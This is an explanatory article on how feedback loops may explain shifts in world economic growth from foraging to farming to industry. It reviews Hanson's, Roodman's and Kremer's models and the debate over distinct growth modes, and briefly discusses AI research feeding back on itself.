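# Feedback loops and the transitions between modes of economic growth, from farming and industry to AI

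## What is a growth mode, and how does feedback set a growth rate?

Economic growth is the rise in the amount of goods and services that people produce. Its pace has varied enormously over human history. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), a statistical study of world output since prehistory. Growth sped up notably with the agricultural revolution, which began some ten thousand years ago, and again with the Industrial Revolution of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

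One explanation traces both to feedback, meaning that what an economy makes today helps it make more tomorrow. On this account, each acceleration began when a stronger or faster feedback loop took hold. Economists have recently applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

### Growth rates, doubling times and growth modes

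A growth rate is the increase in a quantity over some period, as a share of the starting amount. An economy that produces 100 units one year and 102 the next has grown by 2%. Because each year's growth builds on the last, an economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years rather than 50. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. Growth of 0.1% a year therefore means a doubling about every 700 years, and a doubling in 19 years, like the one after 2000, means growth of about 3.7% a year.

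A growth mode is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly steady rate. A large change in that rate separates one mode from the next. The usual candidates are foraging, farming and industry, which Robin Hanson (2000) modelled as successive periods of constant growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The term describes the world total, not every society in it. Industrial capitalism still coexists with agrarian life and some foraging, as Lenton and Scheffer (2024) point out in *Spread of the cycles*. World output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more, and its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person.

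### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output becomes an input to its later output. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes further change in the same direction. The systems analyst Donella Meadows gives the examples of a bank balance, where interest adds to the sum that earns interest, and influenza, where each person who catches it can infect others. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cooling room. Engineers call these two kinds of loop positive and negative feedback, but the terms do not mean good and bad.

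Reinforcing loops seldom run unchecked for long. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and Meadows expects some balancing loop to set in sooner or later in most systems. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, put both kinds of loop into one equation for a population of size x:

R = Rₘ − cx − w/x

Here R is the growth rate over one generation and Rₘ is its ceiling. The term w/x stands for hazards that people overcome by cooperating. It shrinks as the population x grows, so when the population is small, adding people raises the growth rate. The term cx stands for competition over resources. It increases with the population and eventually outweighs the gains from cooperation. The growth rate therefore rises, peaks where x equals the square root of w/c, and then falls.

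Lima and colleagues fitted the equation to eight regions of the prehistoric world, using the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as an indirect measure of its population. They reported that growth during the great expansions resembled the pattern of the Industrial Revolution. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it is better evidence that growth rates can rise with population size than for any particular rate.

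### The growth equation

A simpler equation is enough to sort the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the stock that grows, such as output, population or technology, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p describes how strongly the yearly addition responds to the size of the stock. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

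Each time the stock doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an addition, but the amount added per year has also risen by a factor of 2^p. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the one before.

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Successive doublings in years, if the first takes 100 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 100, 141, 200, 283, 400 | Slowing |
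| 1 | 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 100, 71, 50, 35, 25 | Hyperbolic |

The gaps widen quickly. After ten doublings, when the stock is about a thousand times its original size, the next doubling takes 3,200 years at p = 0.5 and just over 3 years at p = 1.5. At p = 0.5 the stock never stops rising, but the percentage added each year keeps shrinking.

In hyperbolic growth, shown in the last row of the table, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them take only about 341 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and as Roodman recounts, it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. World population had stopped following the curve by the 1970s.

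The equation must have stopped describing the world by such a date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI systems, compares this with exponential growth, which often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Subtracting a small term from the exponential equation, to give dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, barely changes early growth but makes the stock level off at K. A hyperbolic curve can likewise fit well over a long period of growth and then fail near the limit.

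With the loop alone, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, which looks like a fluke, yet a growth mode is by definition a long stretch of roughly steady growth. Growth can also be steady with p below 1 if some input grows at its own pace outside the loop. Suppose the yearly additions to A are also proportional to a workforce that grows by n per cent a year. The growth rate of A then settles at n/(1−p) per cent. With the workforce growing by 1% a year, A grows by 2% a year at p = 0.5, 4% at p = 0.75 and 10% at p = 0.9, so the loop amplifies growth that comes from outside it. Roodman likewise notes that steady positive growth essentially never occurs in standard growth models where every input is itself a product of the economy. Modellers get it by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate.

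### How strong is a loop?

The exponent p summarises everything that links the size of a stock to its own increase. To see what determines p, economists break the loop into links and measure each by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Loop strength is the product of the elasticities around a loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to model AI research, but the method suits any loop.

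In a farming society whose population quickly rises to whatever number its food supply can support, better technique feeds more people, and more people find more new technique. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 1% improvement in technique supports 0.8% more people, and that 1% more people make 0.5% more discoveries a year. The 1% improvement then raises yearly discoveries by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. Elasticities multiply along a loop because each link acts on the output of the previous one. One weak link is therefore enough to make the whole loop weak. If more people made hardly any more discoveries, better technique would lead to few further discoveries even if it fed many more people.

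Technique may also affect discovery directly, without any change in population, because inventors build on what they know. Suppose 1% more technique raises discoveries by 0.3% through this route. Both routes act on the same flow of discoveries at the same time, so this adds to the 0.4% that comes through population, for a total of 0.7%. That total is p. In this imaginary society, each doubling of technique would take 1.23 times as long as the last. The direct effect could also be negative, lowering p, if the easy discoveries were gone and each advance made the next one harder.

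When the total exceeds 1, the growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input grows, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Adding up the loops works when a single stock accumulates. For several stocks that accumulate together, such as knowledge and machines, Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticities into a matrix. Acceleration then requires the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole set of loops reinforces itself, to exceed 1.

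### What feedback has to do to change a growth rate

Most technologies arguably feed back on themselves, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the fact that farming or steam power did so explains very little. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of better computer chips running better chip-design software. That loop has not changed the world economy's growth mode. Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries well below 1, so steady progress in those industries has required ever more research. An explanation of a transition therefore has to identify something about the loop that changed, and there are three candidates.

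A loop can get stronger. Lenton and Scheffer describe this as the usual picture in the theory of long-run growth, where faster-growing versions of the economy replace slower ones because of stronger reinforcing feedback. In the example of the growing workforce, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 doubled the steady growth rate, from 2% to 4%. If p passes 1, there is no steady rate, and growth accelerates for as long as p stays above 1. While p is 1.5, for example, the growth rate rises with the square root of the stock, so it becomes ten times as high when the stock grows a hundredfold. If p then drops back to 1 because some link has weakened, the faster rate persists, which on a long chart would look like a step from one growth mode to the next.

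The cycle can also get shorter while each trip around it yields as much as before. A herd that grows by half every 20 years doubles in about 34 years; if it grew by half every 10 years, it would double in about 17. The time one trip takes, called the generation time, differs from the doubling time, which also depends on the yield of each trip. If p is 1 or above, a shorter cycle raises the growth rate permanently. If p is below 1, the growth rate rises temporarily, then returns to the pace that the outside input allows.

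The remaining possibility is that the loop starts to produce an input that used to be fixed. Suppose additions to technology depend on the number of researchers and on the square root of existing technology. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent p is 0.5 and growth slows. If better technology brings a proportional increase in researchers, the extra loop adds 1 to p, making it 1.5, and growth becomes hyperbolic, even though discoveries still depend on existing knowledge in the same way. This change can move an economy from the top row of the table to the bottom one, and it fits Roodman's observation that steady growth depends on some input the economy does not produce.

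The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a case of this kind in 1985, which Ord retells. Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers at regular intervals. If programs running on those computers took over the engineering, each doubling of speed would also double the pace of the work. Successive doublings would then take two years, one year, half a year, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord adds that Solomonoff's sketch leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that the real doublings have needed.

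These three changes give a common test for the farming, industrial and AI cases. Two loops recur in the comparison. In the machine-makes-machine loop, capital goods (machines, buildings and other lasting equipment) combine with energy and labour to produce more capital goods. In the mind-makes-mind loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems or more of them.

In 2021, the economic researcher Tom Davidson compared the second of these to a much older loop. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes his work as follows. More ideas used to lead to more people, who produced more ideas, and AI systems would now take the place of the people. The loop would then produce its own research labour. Chan and colleagues argue that the cycle could also be short, because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately,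 whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The loop's strength depends on the elasticities of its links, so these two properties are not enough to determine it.

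## Does the historical record show distinct growth modes?

Feedback can explain transitions between growth modes only if those transitions happened. Growth might instead have sped up along one continuous curve, with "farming" and "industry" as convenient names for parts of it. Nobody measured world output until modern times, so both interpretations rely on reconstructed estimates, and the choice between them depends partly on how researchers filled the gaps.

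### Hanson's sequence of modes

Hanson argued for distinct growth modes by fitting equations to two million years of world output. He revised his paper more than once in 2000 and tried two equations that give quite different doubling times. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision unless another version is named.

His main source was a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) multiplied estimates of world population and output per person. For early periods, he inferred output per person from population growth, since populations in poor societies tend to grow when people have more to live on. He also "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied output per person by an extra factor of four since 1800, because ordinary statistics miss much of the value of new kinds of goods.

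Hanson kept DeLong's preferred series but replaced its oldest population figures with two newer estimates: about ten thousand people in 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points.

Hanson first modelled world output as a sum of exponentials, in which each mode is a term with its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice, and it changes the growth of total output only once it makes up a large share of that total. Three terms fitted the data visibly badly, so Hanson used four, although one of them doesn't correspond to any obvious way of life.

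His second equation combines an old mode, which alone would produce x, with a new mode, which alone would produce y:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form, because a single number, a, determines how readily one thing replaces the other. If a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, C is close to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly from one mode to the other. If a is close to 0, the change is very slow.

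| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Became the largest term | Doubling time, CES form | Became the larger part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two equations have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES form. Hanson prefers the CES form, in which farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. In the sum, the growth rate rises from farming to industry in two smaller jumps, of roughly fifteenfold and fourfold. So even if we accept the data and the general approach, we can't tell from the fit alone whether industrialisation was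 one transition or two.

The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson reads this as substitution in the first case and complementarity in the second. Farming displaced foraging because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial technology.

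The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ) on the new mode. With Hanson's estimates, farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is fewer than three farming doublings. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, which is nearly 70 industry doublings. The farming transition is therefore sharp only relative to how slowly the farming economy grew.

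The world's change to industry might also look gradual because countries industrialised at different times. Many abrupt national changes on different dates would add up to a smooth world total, even without complementarity.

### How far the fit can be trusted

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is a projection. World output has never doubled that fast, and in the CES form growth was still rising toward that pace. This fit puts the midpoint of the transition at 2020, when growth should have reached about half of its eventual 11% a year. For 2000 to 2019, the equation implies a doubling time of about 13 years, but in Roodman's series output took 19 years to double. DeLong's allowance for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points a year if it continued, which is less than half of the gap between the two growth rates.

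Hanson ran a similar check, fitting both equations to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold over that century in his series. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth. The CES form forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060. His preferred equation has therefore forecast too little growth for the twentieth century and too much for the first decades of the twenty-first.

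The foraging mode, at the other end of the series, depends on very few numbers. Growth from ten thousand people in 2 million BC to the usual estimate of 4 million in 10,000 BC implies between eight and nine doublings, or an average of one every 230,000 years. That average is fairly robust, because the older population figures that Hanson discarded imply about 200,000 years. The claim that growth was steady is weaker, because it relies on a single estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC. Roodman found that this estimate seems to contain an arithmetical error, since the population density and land area behind it multiply to 9.65 million. If the larger number were right, the population would have shrunk by 10,000 BC. He adds that the genetic evidence for 2 million BC concerns only the ancestors of people now living, and other humans may have been alive at the time.

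### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson then asked what a further transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the CES fit, each mode's doubling time was shorter than the previous one's by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the past factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson describes a doubling time "measured in days" and writes that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. If the economy came to double every two or three weeks, it would grow by a larger factor within six years of the first visible effects than it had in the two million years before them.

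The three results agree closely because the three factors happen to be similar, but one of those factors isn't economic. It compares the growth of foraging with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Without it, the extrapolation is based on only two transitions. The sum of exponentials, applied in the same way, gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, so the choice of equation alone can change the answer from weeks to years.

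The predicted dates of the next transition are even less certain. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as some earlier mode. Depending on the mode chosen and the method of counting, this puts the next transition anywhere from 1963 to 2162, and some of the calculated dates had already passed when he wrote. He concluded that timing is less reliable than growth rates, and the misses described above support him, at least on timing.

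Two past cases are enough to show that a hundredfold change in the growth rate is possible, but too few to establish how large such changes usually are or that another one is due.

### One accelerating curve

Hanson also fitted a simple hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. It did worse than his other equations but had fewer parameters to adjust. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his statistical study, Roodman (2020) asks whether such a curve fits better once it allows for chance.

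His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people producing $400 each at 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. He mildly prefers this starting date to an earlier one, partly because older figures are even more conjectural and partly because language, which lets ideas spread between strangers, may have changed how growth works. Informally, his model is:

growth rate = sYᴮ + δ + random shock

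Y is world output and s is a constant. δ is a steady gain or loss that doesn't depend on size. In the fit it was a small loss, as if some of what people had built up were always decaying. B equals p − 1, where p is the exponent in the basic growth equation, so growth accelerates whenever B is above 0.

The shocks matter because their effects persist. A plague that cuts output leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a curve to the data and treated each deviation as a separate error. Roodman instead modeled growth as a continuous random process, using mathematics that financial economists use to price options, so that each shock affects all later growth.

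He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55 and each doubling of output takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. He simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047.

Like any hyperbolic curve, the model must fail before that date, and Roodman looks for what it leaves out. It assumes, for instance, that innovations spread instantly, when in reality they take time. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could end in a boom or a crash.

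The model does badly outside the series it was designed for. When fitted to output per person alone, it gives a B of 1.7, and its median simulation reaches infinity by 6600 BC. When extended back a million years, it implies a 98% chance that humanity would never have taken off. A model with only one growing quantity seems unable to reproduce both the long period in which population grew while living standards stayed flat and the later period in which living standards rose.

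In the most informative test for growth modes, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before a given date and then simulated forward to that date. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations that started from 1700. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to early industrial growth. The four points since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and in no particular order. The clusters suggest that growth jumped in the nineteenth century and has more recently been slower and steadier than the model implies, which is roughly the pattern a separate industrial mode would produce.

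This test goes back only to 1600, so it can't check for a break when farming began. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden changes over the whole record by asking whether output had ever doubled at least four times as fast as in any earlier doubling. It found two apparent cases, including one in which output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, after every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. On Roodman's curve, growth would take three or four doublings to speed up that much. But the group took its figures from Wikipedia, and world output in 4000 BC is too uncertain for one doubling to be strong evidence.

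### Garfinkel's objections and Roodman's reply

The researcher Ben Garfinkel disputed the single-curve reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an informal review of the evidence on growth before modern times. He tested and rejected the hypothesis that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. The economist Michael Kremer had supported that hypothesis in 1993 with a regression on world population, but Garfinkel thought it showed only that population growth had sped up, which was already well known.

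Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. He argued that the data are too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up in the period before the Industrial Revolution. If it wasn't, the record contains a late jump, and a smooth curve fitted through it would misleadingly show growth accelerating all along.

In the online discussion of the review, Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to the curve, but he thought it more likely that growth within each era followed no simple pattern and just stayed below some rough ceiling. He expected growth before farming to be especially irregular, because human evolution and shifts in climate probably drove most changes in population.

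Roodman first objects that the hypothesis being tested is too narrow. A growth rate proportional to output means that B equals 1, but growth accelerates toward infinity for any B above 0. Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Evidence against Kremer's value of 1 is therefore not evidence against an accelerating curve. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't address the possibility that growth before 1700 wasn't accelerating at all.

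Roodman also objected to the way people compare such models. Any curve fits any data if one treats the misses as noise. To say that one model fits better than another, a researcher has to specify what the noise should look like and then check whether the misses match. Kremer had made such a check, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had dismissed the regression too quickly.

On the central question, though, Roodman conceded that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic." He had built his model partly to test whether the apparent breaks could be chance variation around a smooth trend, and he found that for the industrial period they could not.

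He denied that this makes the future any calmer. If each mode lasts for the same number of doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the previous one, all the modes after the next will together take about 1% as long as the next one itself. Growth in steps can therefore reach infinity in finite time, just as growth along a curve can. But this requires the steps to keep coming, and Roodman himself gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

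### What the data can support

Most of this dispute is about centuries for which the numbers are close to guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the long-run datasets, calls the method behind all six of its candidate population series "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates both Roodman and DeLong used, wrote in 1978 that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The six series seldom disagree by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

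Roodman took his error margins from a database built for climate modelling. They are 1% for the year 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. The true figure for AD 1 could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to one and three-quarters of it. The top of that range is seven times the bottom, a difference equal to more than 2,500 years of growth at Hanson's farming rate. With that much uncertainty, the series can't show whether growth in the millennia around AD 1 was steady, rising or falling.

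Estimates of output per person are no better. The Angus Maddison figures that Roodman used show it falling from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method has it rising from $404 to $494 and then to $512 over the same dates. For dates in between, Roodman assumed income per person moved in the same direction as population. His series therefore shows incomes falling between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed many Europeans, although historians think incomes in Europe rose afterwards.

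He checked how much such errors matter by scaling the whole series up or down by its margins of error, which moved the oldest figures most. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of infinity between 2043 and 2050. The estimate therefore holds if the old figures are all too high or all too low. But the check doesn't cover figures that are too high in one century and too low in the next, which are the errors that could create or hide a break. The result also can't be tested against an independent history, because Eurasia dominates the total throughout and the series for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain.

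Growth was still much faster in the industrial era than in the farming era, even allowing for errors in the early estimates. In Roodman's series, output grew by a factor of about 460 between 10,000 BC and 1820, doubling roughly every 1,300 years on average. From 1820 to 2019 it grew about a hundredfold, doubling every 30 years. If the figure for 10,000 BC were too high or too low by a factor of two, the first average would still be between about 1,200 and 1,500 years. It is nearly as certain that average growth before farming was much slower, because output doubled so few times over such a long period.

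Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than an accelerating curve fitted to earlier output would predict, and growth since about 1960 has been slower. Both findings depend mostly on the better data available for recent centuries. The data can't show whether growth rose gradually during the farming era or stayed roughly level until something changed.

### New loops, or one loop throughout

If the single curve is right, the feedback account needs only one loop, with a strength that stays above 1. The loop doesn't have to change at a transition, because it produces faster growth in a larger economy. In a simple example from Roodman, an economy doubles its labour, machines, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. If people reinvest the same share of that larger output, every input triples in the next period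 and output grows ninefold, to 36 times its original level.

This version explains the long acceleration simply but has trouble with the past century, when growth should have kept speeding up. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson favours models in which ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates in these models only while extra output leads to extra people, so they are consistent with the absence of any acceleration since about 1880. On this view, acceleration ended because extra output stopped leading to extra people. A one-variable model can't represent that change because it doesn't separate people from output.

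If growth came in distinct modes, the feedback account needs a separate cause for each break. Hanson suggests that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. The old feedback loop would bring the economy to that threshold, and a new one would then take over. He proposes science, as a network of specialists, as a possible cause of the shift to industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double, so science was already growing at roughly the later industrial pace. He calls the evidence weak, and many things grow quickly while they are small.

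A participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's review described how such a takeover might have worked for farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. If found food barely grows and made food grows steadily, the growth rate of the total jumps when made food becomes the larger part, even though neither source's growth rate has changed. This account offers a possible mechanism for Hanson's sum of exponentials.

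A theory of growth modes must also explain why growth is steady between breaks, and growth within a mode may not be exponential. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises in constant steps whose size changes only at rare breaks. This corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. New knowledge would then add to productivity without making the next addition any larger. Total output could still grow at a steady percentage rate for a time, because the numbers of workers and machines grow too, but the feedback would have to come from growth in those numbers.

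Neither reading fits the whole record. The nineteenth-century rise is the best evidence for a break, and so for some change in the feedback loops behind growth. The numbers for the farming era are consistent with both readings, so the case for a loop there must rest on evidence about how food, population and technique affected one another.

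## Which feedback loops drove growth under farming?

Early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did, according to Lenton and Scheffer's review of the feedback loops behind past revolutions, so the spread of farming needs explaining. People could easily learn to domesticate plants and animals, and they took up farming independently in at least six to ten places after the last ice age. Some societies later went back to foraging, but most kept farming even though the work was often harder.

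### Why people started farming and seldom stopped

Lenton and Scheffer favour an explanation based on population density. Where people are scarce, an hour of foraging brings in a lot of food. As their numbers grow, each extra hour brings in less, because others have already taken the nearest food. Early farmers had plenty of land to convert, so an extra hour of farming brought in about as much as the hour before.

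Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of farming always yields 1,000 kilocalories. An extra hour of foraging yields 1,500 on almost empty land, but this falls by 100 for each person per ten square kilometres. With three people in that area, foraging yields 1,200 and nobody has a reason to farm. With five, the yields are equal, and with more than five, people get more food by doing some farming. Lenton and Scheffer call this point a critical population density. A society can reach it through population growth, scarcer wild food or better crops.

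Evidence from the places where farming began fits population growth better than scarcity as an explanation for why people started farming. A team including Patrick Kavanagh built a model that predicts how many people a landscape can support and applied it to climates as far back as 21,000 years ago. Its predictors included the productivity and stability of the environment and the distance to the coast, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *New Clues to the Origins of Agriculture*. Seed World's *On the Origins of Agriculture, Researchers Uncover New Clues* reports that conditions had improved in all 12 centres of origin and the land could have supported more people. Better conditions would also have helped foragers, so hunger alone is unlikely to have driven people to farm. The model estimates only potential populations, so it doesn't show how many people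 actually lived there.

At the critical density, foraging becomes worthwhile again if the population falls or game returns, which is consistent with the many societies that mixed foraging and farming. But farming also increases the density of edible plants and animals, so the same land supports more people, and this makes it harder to return to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer describe this as a ratchet. Suppose wild food in the example can feed at most eight people per ten square kilometres, and farming has raised the population to 20. A return to foraging would leave 12 people without food, even if the other eight would eat better for less work.

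Farming could therefore take over without making the average person better off, as long as farmers became more numerous. Under Lenton and Scheffer's approach, which they call "spread of the cycles", a way of life comes to dominate if it spreads faster or lasts longer than its rivals.

### The loops that increased the food supply

Lenton and Scheffer collected the feedback loops that other researchers had proposed for farming and diagrammed their causes and effects. Several start with settlement. A nomadic life limits family size, so settled families could have more children. The larger population then depended more on crops, which kept it settled. Children can do useful work on a farm but seldom help much with foraging, so larger families also produced more food. People who stay in one place can accumulate possessions, and the resulting differences in status could create demand for luxury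 foods, although some societies actively resisted this.

Working the land created other feedback loops. Livestock manure raised yields, and higher yields supported more people and animals. Human waste could also fertilize the soil. Canals and irrigation channels brought more water to crops, terraces slowed erosion, and draft animals made farm work more efficient. Farmers also burned forest to clear land, and their grazing animals ate the saplings that would have grown back. In many climates, the open land then burned more often on its own, which kept trees away and left less wild food for any foragers nearby.

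Dense farming populations tended to expand into areas that foragers had settled more sparsely. In Europe, evidence suggests that farming spread mainly because farmers moved, and less because foragers copied them. States added another loop, in which productive farming supported armies and states with stronger armies displaced weaker neighbours. Agricultural states may have had three times the population density of farming regions without states.

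These diagrams show the direction of each effect but not its size. Lenton and Scheffer say that researchers often lack the data and models to compare competing explanations, and they present the diagrams as an early step towards testing them. Many of the loops also eventually stop increasing the food supply, because a community can clear a forest or terrace a hillside only once. For growth to continue over thousands of years, people had to keep finding new ways to produce food, so the loop through innovation matters most. More people have more ideas, the ideas increase the food supply, and more food supports more people.

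### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer, whose regression Garfinkel disputed, put this loop into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He combined Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population with the view that a larger population contains more potential inventors. The number of inventors matters because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. Inventing a plough, for example, takes no more work if ten million farmers will use it than if ten will.

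The first equation describes output:

Y = A × N^α × T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, N is the number of people and T is the amount of land. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to people, and it is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Land is fixed, so we can set T to 1. Dividing by N gives income per person:

y = A / N^(1−α)

Better technology raises income, and more people lower it.

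The second step is Malthus's. Population rises when income per person is above some level ȳ and falls when it is below. If population adjusts immediately, income is always ȳ, and the number of people is

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Land's share of output is 1−α. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half of the crop. If the share is one-third, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

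The third step links people to ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. If g is research productivity per person, then:

growth rate of technology = gN

Population grows three times as fast, so:

growth rate of population = 3gN

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population. This means the exponent p in the growth equation from the start is 2, and growth is hyperbolic.

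For example, suppose that a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, or 50,000 people, and that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. At 200 million, the population grows by 0.1% a year, or 200,000 people. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 100 to 200 million takes 1,000 years, from 200 to 400 million takes 500, and from 400 to 800 million takes 250.

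In the population figures Kremer used, those doublings took about 1,100, 870 and 300 years, with the last ending in the 1770s. The middle doubling is much too slow, partly because it includes the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

### Does population growth follow population?

Kremer tested the prediction that larger populations grow faster, using 37 population growth rates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. If technology advanced independently of population, there would be no such relationship. The estimate was almost the same when he used only the data after 200 BC, and three other population series also showed a strong positive relationship.

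The data are poor, but he argues that random errors would make the pattern he found look weaker. If the estimate of one year's population is too low, growth afterward looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. He also considered whether the people who compiled the figures had built his theory into them. McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas was his main source, seem to assume the opposite pattern, in which population jumps after a major invention and then levels off.

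Random errors are only part of the problem, and later datasets can't settle the matter because they reuse earlier figures. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his estimates before 1500, and DeLong took his early population figures from Kremer, as *What We Owe the Future* notes.

The figures also fit the model badly within the farming era. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, when there were 50 to 150 million people, but by only 0.07% a year between AD 1 and 1600, when there were 170 to 545 million. Under the model, growth should have been faster in the second period. Kremer compares the 0.07% with an average of 0.04% for 10,000 BC to AD 1, which hides the faster growth between 1000 and 200 BC. The overall relationship between population size and growth comes largely from very slow growth before farming and very fast growth after 1700. This supports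 Garfinkel's objection that the regression shows little more than that population growth sped up.

### Regions that lost contact

The second test avoids some of these problems because it compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, and their technology should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

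| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | none given |

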